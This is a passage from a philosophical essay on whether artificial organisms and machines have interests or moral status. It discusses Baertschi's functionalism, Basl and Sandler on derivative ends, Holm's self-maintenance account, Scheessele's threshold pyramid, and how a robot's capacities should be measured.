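Douglas and colleagues make origin irrelevant by basing moral status on something other than function. Baertschi (2009), in *La vie artificielle*, a study for the Swiss federal ethics committee on nonhuman biotechnology, reaches the same conclusion about origin while keeping function at the center. His argument has four steps:

1. A being's moral status depends on its essential intrinsic properties, which characterize it in itself rather than in relation to its surroundings. A person stranded alone on a desert island, whom nobody loves, is still self-conscious. Whether people made a being or nature did is not an intrinsic property.
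2. The essential properties of living things include self-organization, autonomy, the capacity to react, reproduction, evolution and metabolism. The list is open, and a living thing need not have every property on it. For example, a worker bee is alive even though she can't reproduce.
3. These properties are probably all functional, although metabolism may be an exception. This means that different materials can realize them.
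4. A being with these properties has ends of its own, and so a good of its own, which gives it value for its own sake.

Baertschi borrows an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober to explain the third step. One mousetrap is made of wire, wood and cheese, another of plastic and poison, and a third of a group of philosophers holding upturned wastepaper baskets. Each is a physical object, but no shared physical property makes them all mousetraps. If being alive is like being a mousetrap, a living thing could be made of something other than the carbon compounds found in every organism we know.

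An artificial organism therefore has the same moral status as a natural organism with the same essential properties. If scientists recreated a Neanderthal from its genetic program, we would have to treat it as a person. One objection is that making something can give its maker property rights over it. Baertschi agrees, except when the thing is a human being, but he thinks these rights affect only the organism's relations to people. For example, a patent might make a bacterium more expensive without changing what it is.

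This gives artificial bacteria little protection. Baertschi thinks the value of a being with its own good depends mainly on the kind of good it has, and that a bacterium's good is infinitely smaller than a human being's, so human interests regularly come first. He would agree with Douglas and colleagues about the swamp person and the artificial chimpanzee, but not about Arto. If Arto were really alive, Baertschi would give it the same very small value as a natural cell of its kind, whereas Douglas and colleagues doubt that merely being alive gives either cell any value.

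Baertschi's argument contains a tension. He uses Wright's definition, on which a thing's function is what it does that explains why it is there, and that explanation usually involves the thing's history. Sober's mousetraps instead illustrate that a thing can play a given role whatever its history or material. A mousetrap that assembled itself by chance in a junkyard could catch mice, but it wouldn't be there because it caught them. So if functions in Wright's sense give organisms their value, an organism's origin may matter after all. Baertschi could avoid this by saying that a cell's membrane is there now because of what it does now to keep the cell going. That is close to the organizational account, which seems to suit his conclusion better than a purely historical one.

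Baertschi also discusses Tierra, a computer simulation by the biologist Thomas Ray. Its programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and those that copy themselves better crowd out the rest. Ray thinks they are literally alive. Baertschi finds it hard to say whether they are, but he thinks anything that realizes the functional properties of life is alive. If Ray were right, someone who switched off the computer would destroy a large number of beings, each with a good of its own. Baertschi could reply that they count for very little, like bacteria. But a person might doubt that these properties are enough to give something a good, because it is much easier to believe that a program copies itself than that copying itself is good for it.

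### Telephones, corkscrews and flames

Biocentrists have long faced the objection that their arguments also imply that ordinary artifacts have interests. Joel Feinberg granted in 1974 that plants need water, but he thought they need it in the same sense that a car needs gas. He argued that plants and cars have functions only because people take an interest in what they do. As Holm describes the resulting problem of scope, biocentrists must explain how an oak can have interests of its own without making telephones and thermostats morally considerable too.

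Varner accepted that if his view gave interests to can openers and cars, we should give up the biological part of it. But he argues that artifacts have no biological functions because they aren't products of natural selection. This excludes cars, but not everything people make. Christopher Langton, who studied artificial life, said that Tierra produces genuine natural selection inside a computer. If he was right, Tierra's programs satisfy Varner's condition and Arto does not, which seems backwards.

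Goodpaster and Taylor also denied that artifacts have a welfare. According to *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, many people think the relevant difference is that a machine's ends derive from ours, while an organism's ends are its own. Basl thinks this objection fails to distinguish two ways ends can be derivative, and he has developed his reply further with Ronald Sandler.

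A thing is use-derivative if it exists only because we have a use for it. Crops are use-derivative, but a drought would still be bad for a field of corn that the farmer had abandoned. If we cleared a forest and replanted it with the same species, the new trees would have the same interests as the old ones. So a thing can exist for someone else's purposes and still have ends of its own.

A thing's ends are explanation-derivative if we can't explain why it has them without mentioning someone else's intentions. A corkscrew's ends are like this, but Basl thinks those of many living things are too. Dogs are the way they are partly because of what early humans wanted from them. He adds that if a father strongly influenced his child's choice of career, a promotion would still be good for the child. Anyone who thinks that derivative ends can't give a machine interests would therefore have to deny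 interests to many organisms. Basl concludes that if nonsentient organisms have interests based on their ends, machines have them too.

The corn and dog examples are good evidence against the view that human involvement automatically deprives a thing of interests, but weaker evidence that a corkscrew has any. We already believe that the child can benefit from a promotion, because the child has wishes and a life that can go well or badly. The father's influence explains why this particular job is good for the child, but not why anything is. We don't yet have a reason to think that anything is good for the corkscrew rather than, as Moosavi holds, for its users.

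*Teleology and biocentrism* (Holm 2017) criticizes Basl and Sandler for using selection to explain the ends of organisms, and considers whether the organizational account could solve the problem of scope instead. Holm's earlier paper argues that this account can give interests to both natural and artificial organisms while distinguishing them from artifacts. Arto helps to maintain the membrane that keeps it alive, so a damaged membrane frustrates one of Arto's interests even though Arto has no ancestors. A telephone does nothing to keep itself in existence, and our reason to repair it depends on our wanting to make calls.

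But a candle flame also keeps itself going. Holm acknowledges that the organizational account gives a flame an end, or goal. If having an end were enough for having interests, blowing out a candle would be bad for the flame.

A defender could reply that a flame has no distinct parts with functions of their own. If a thing has interests only when its parts have functions, then the flame has none and Arto does. This gives the right answer, but it isn't obvious why. Distinct parts make it possible to say what each contributes to keeping the whole going, but they don't explain why keeping the whole going should be good for it. If that needs no explanation for Arto, someone might ask why it needs one for the flame.

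The following table compares four views of what gives a thing interests.

| Basis of interests | Oak | Arto | Car | Candle flame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection (Varner) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Selection of any kind (Basl and Sandler) | Yes | Yes, if its makers chose its parts for what they do | Yes | No |
| Self-maintenance (Holm) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, unless distinct parts are also necessary |
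| Suffering and enjoyment (Singer) | No | No | No | No |

Most biocentrists would want the answers "yes, yes, no, no". The self-maintenance test comes closest to giving them, but it might not always exclude machines. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger helps to keep itself running, though it can't build or repair its own parts. An automated factory could do more if its robots mined metal, generated power, and replaced each other and the factory's machinery as they wore out. The factory's distinct parts and the whole would then maintain each other. By this test, the factory would have interests, while the individual robots might only have functions within it, as a heart does in a body. A biocentrist could accept this result, but they could no longer say that only living things have interests unless they called the factory alive.

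### What machines would need

Even if machines have interests based on their ends, Basl ranks these teleo interests below legitimate psychological ones. He adds that we rarely frustrate machines' interests, because we usually want a machine to serve its purpose. One exception is a driver who brakes so hard and often that the brakes wear out early.

Basl imagines an artificial consciousness with a mind like ours, one that enjoys things and suffers, remembers and imagines, thinks critically, and acts as a moral agent. He holds that it would be our moral equal on any reasonable theory, whatever it was made of, because beings with equal capacities have equal claims. By the same reasoning, a chimpanzee whose mind was enhanced until it equaled ours would deserve the same protections as a human being. Baertschi agrees that the material doesn't matter, but his argument covers any material that could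 support life, while Basl's concerns materials that could support a mind.

Basl thinks consciousness isn't enough to give a machine psychological interests, because those require attitudes. He imagines a machine that experiences colors but has no feelings about them. Destroying such a remarkable achievement might be a shame, but it wouldn't wrong the machine. Having concepts isn't enough either. A self-driving car might have the concept of a stop sign, in that it reliably recognizes them, and we could perhaps also give it the concept of an authentic life. But suppose the "car" was really a simulation that mistakenly classified itself as a car on a real road. If it had no attitudes about anything, Basl thinks it would be unnatural to say that the mistake made its existence worse.

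It is hard to know whether a machine has attitudes. We believe that other people have minds because they share our ancestry, have bodies like ours and behave as we do. We have similar but weaker evidence about animals. Computers share no ancestors with us and have a completely different structure, and if one produces the sentence "I dislike this", someone may have programmed it to do so. Basl thinks that without a good understanding of which functional arrangements produce mental capacities, we may be largely unable to tell whether machines have minds. Function would then also be relevant as evidence that a machine has a mind, whether or not performing a function is good for the machine.

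Basl wrote that there was "absolutely no evidence" that the most advanced computers were conscious. His examples were chess computers, missile guidance systems, IBM's Watson and Apple's Siri, so his claim doesn't settle whether more recent systems are conscious. He also argued that even if those machines did have attitudes, we had no idea what they were. A computer might enjoy or hate doing what its programmers designed it to do. Basl thought that anyone who failed to respect such unknowable interests would have an excuse, like a careful driver who hits someone who unexpectedly runs into the road, because nobody could reasonably have expected her to foresee the harm.

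This is a good defense of someone who recycles an old computer. It is weaker for people building new kinds of minds, because they can sometimes find out more before going ahead, and ignorance is a less convincing excuse when they chose not to look. Basl partly agrees, since he thinks we must be careful once we believe we are close to creating consciousness, or we could torture beings that deserve our respect. But his argument for ignoring machines' interests in the meantime depends on our recognizing when we have reached that point.

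Scheessele (2018), in *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines*, gives machines roughly the same status as trees. He arranges beings in a pyramid with three thresholds. Moral agents are at the top with full moral status, followed by sentient beings and then beings that merely have a good of their own. Anything else has negligible or minimal status. He assumes that a being that reaches one threshold also reaches those below it. The lowest threshold can depend on function alone, but the higher two depend on the mind, since he treats consciousness as a requirement for moral agency.

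Scheessele's example of a being with only a good of its own is the oak in his yard. When a drought came or the city cut some of the tree's roots to modernize the sewers, it dropped large branches to maintain itself, and it drops acorns on his house every summer. He thinks it does these things for its own ends, without being conscious of them. To show that a machine could also have ends, he describes an experiment by Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz with a NAO, a small humanoid robot. They gave it conditions to check before obeying an order, including whether obeying might cause it needless damage. The robot sat down when they told it to, but when they told it to walk off the edge of a table, it refused until a researcher coaxed it into his arms.

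Scheessele infers that remaining intact was one of the robot's ends, because the researchers selected its rules for their effects. He cites the philosopher Frederik Kaufman, who says it doesn't matter whether a machine's ends came from us, since a person's goals may come from their upbringing. But the robot's behavior doesn't show that remaining intact was good for the robot rather than for the people who paid for it. If the researchers had wanted to study falls, they could have programmed it to look for the edge of the table. By Scheessele's reasoning, falling off would then have been one of its ends, and a railing around the table would have been bad for it.

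Scheessele doubts that any foreseeable machine will reach the higher thresholds, mostly because people can't agree on what a person or consciousness is, and because we can't observe whether another being feels anything. These are good reasons for not being confident that a machine is sentient, but they don't show that it isn't. They therefore don't justify ranking it level with a tree unless we also decide to treat machines as nonsentient until someone proves otherwise. Scheessele supports his ranking with the example of a lifeboat that has room for either a machine or one more human or pet. Most people would choose the human or the pet, but they probably assume that the machine feels nothing. Many would at least hesitate if they learned that it was terrified of drowning.

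Scheessele also suggests that we may have meaningful obligations only to machines with what Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen call functional morality, which means that they act as if they had moral obligations to us. He reasons that moral agency gives a being full status, so an imitation of it might give a machine a little more status than it would otherwise have. However, he doesn't require trees to act as if they had obligations to anyone. If having a good of its own puts a machine on a level with trees, it is unclear why the machine should also need functional morality.

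### A peak without a normal course of development

Neither Basl nor Scheessele discusses when in a machine's existence we should measure its capacities, so the suggestions that follow are not theirs. The artificial chimpanzee develops from an embryo in the usual way, so we can ask about its potential and its lifetime peak as we would for any other chimpanzee. Arto is a little harder to assess, because its kind has no typical level until there are others like it. Many machines have no normal course of development. They leave the factory fully working, and they improve later only if someone updates or rebuilds them.

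Imagine a household robot that scores 20 for planning on the invented scale from earlier, on which an ordinary adult scores 80. Its maker has installed software that would raise its score to 50, but hasn't switched it on. A new processor would raise it to 90. The robot's present capacity and its highest capacity so far are both 20. Its lifetime peak might turn out to be 20, 50 or 90, depending on what its owner decides to pay for. It would be odd if the robot had a stronger claim to protection today because its owner was going to buy the processor next year.

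The robot's potential is harder to determine. It would be 50 if the dormant software counts as part of the robot and the processor, which would have to come from outside, does not. Tooley's kitten suggests that this distinction may matter little. Under it, if the maker sent the software over the internet instead of installing it in advance, the robot would have less potential until the download finished. McMahan couldn't find a clear line between awakening a human being's potential and adding to it, and there is even less reason to expect one for a machine designed to be upgraded.

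For a robot, the equivalent of the species norm would be the typical or intended performance of its model. The maker would then partly determine the robot's status. Suppose a company sells two identical robots, one as a basic model and the other as a faulty example of an advanced model. By this standard, the faulty robot would have a much higher status, though the robots would differ only in what the company had meant to build. This resembles Lloyd's example of the A-humans and B-humans, except that here someone could change a being's status by printing a new label. A maker who wanted to avoid obligations to its products could set a modest specification, much as the scientist in the earlier example decided that the chimpanzee was for experiments.

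Some machines might develop more like children. A robot could start out knowing very little and learn from experience for ten years, without anyone adding parts or rewriting its software. Someone who thinks a newborn's potential gives her a stronger claim would need a reason to deny the same to the robot. They might reply that a newborn can already feel pain and the robot can't, but then they would be relying on the newborn's present capacities instead of her potential.

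The lifetime peak also assumes that we know when one life ends and another begins. If the owner erased the robot's memory and restored its factory settings, we might say that it had lost its earlier capacities, like the person with dementia, or that it was a new individual that had never had them. If she copied its software into a second robot and upgraded only the copy, we would have to decide whether the original shared in the copy's peak. Present capacity avoids most of these problems. A maker can still change a machine's present capacity, but only by changing what the machine can do, so a new label, specification or upgrade plan would make no difference.
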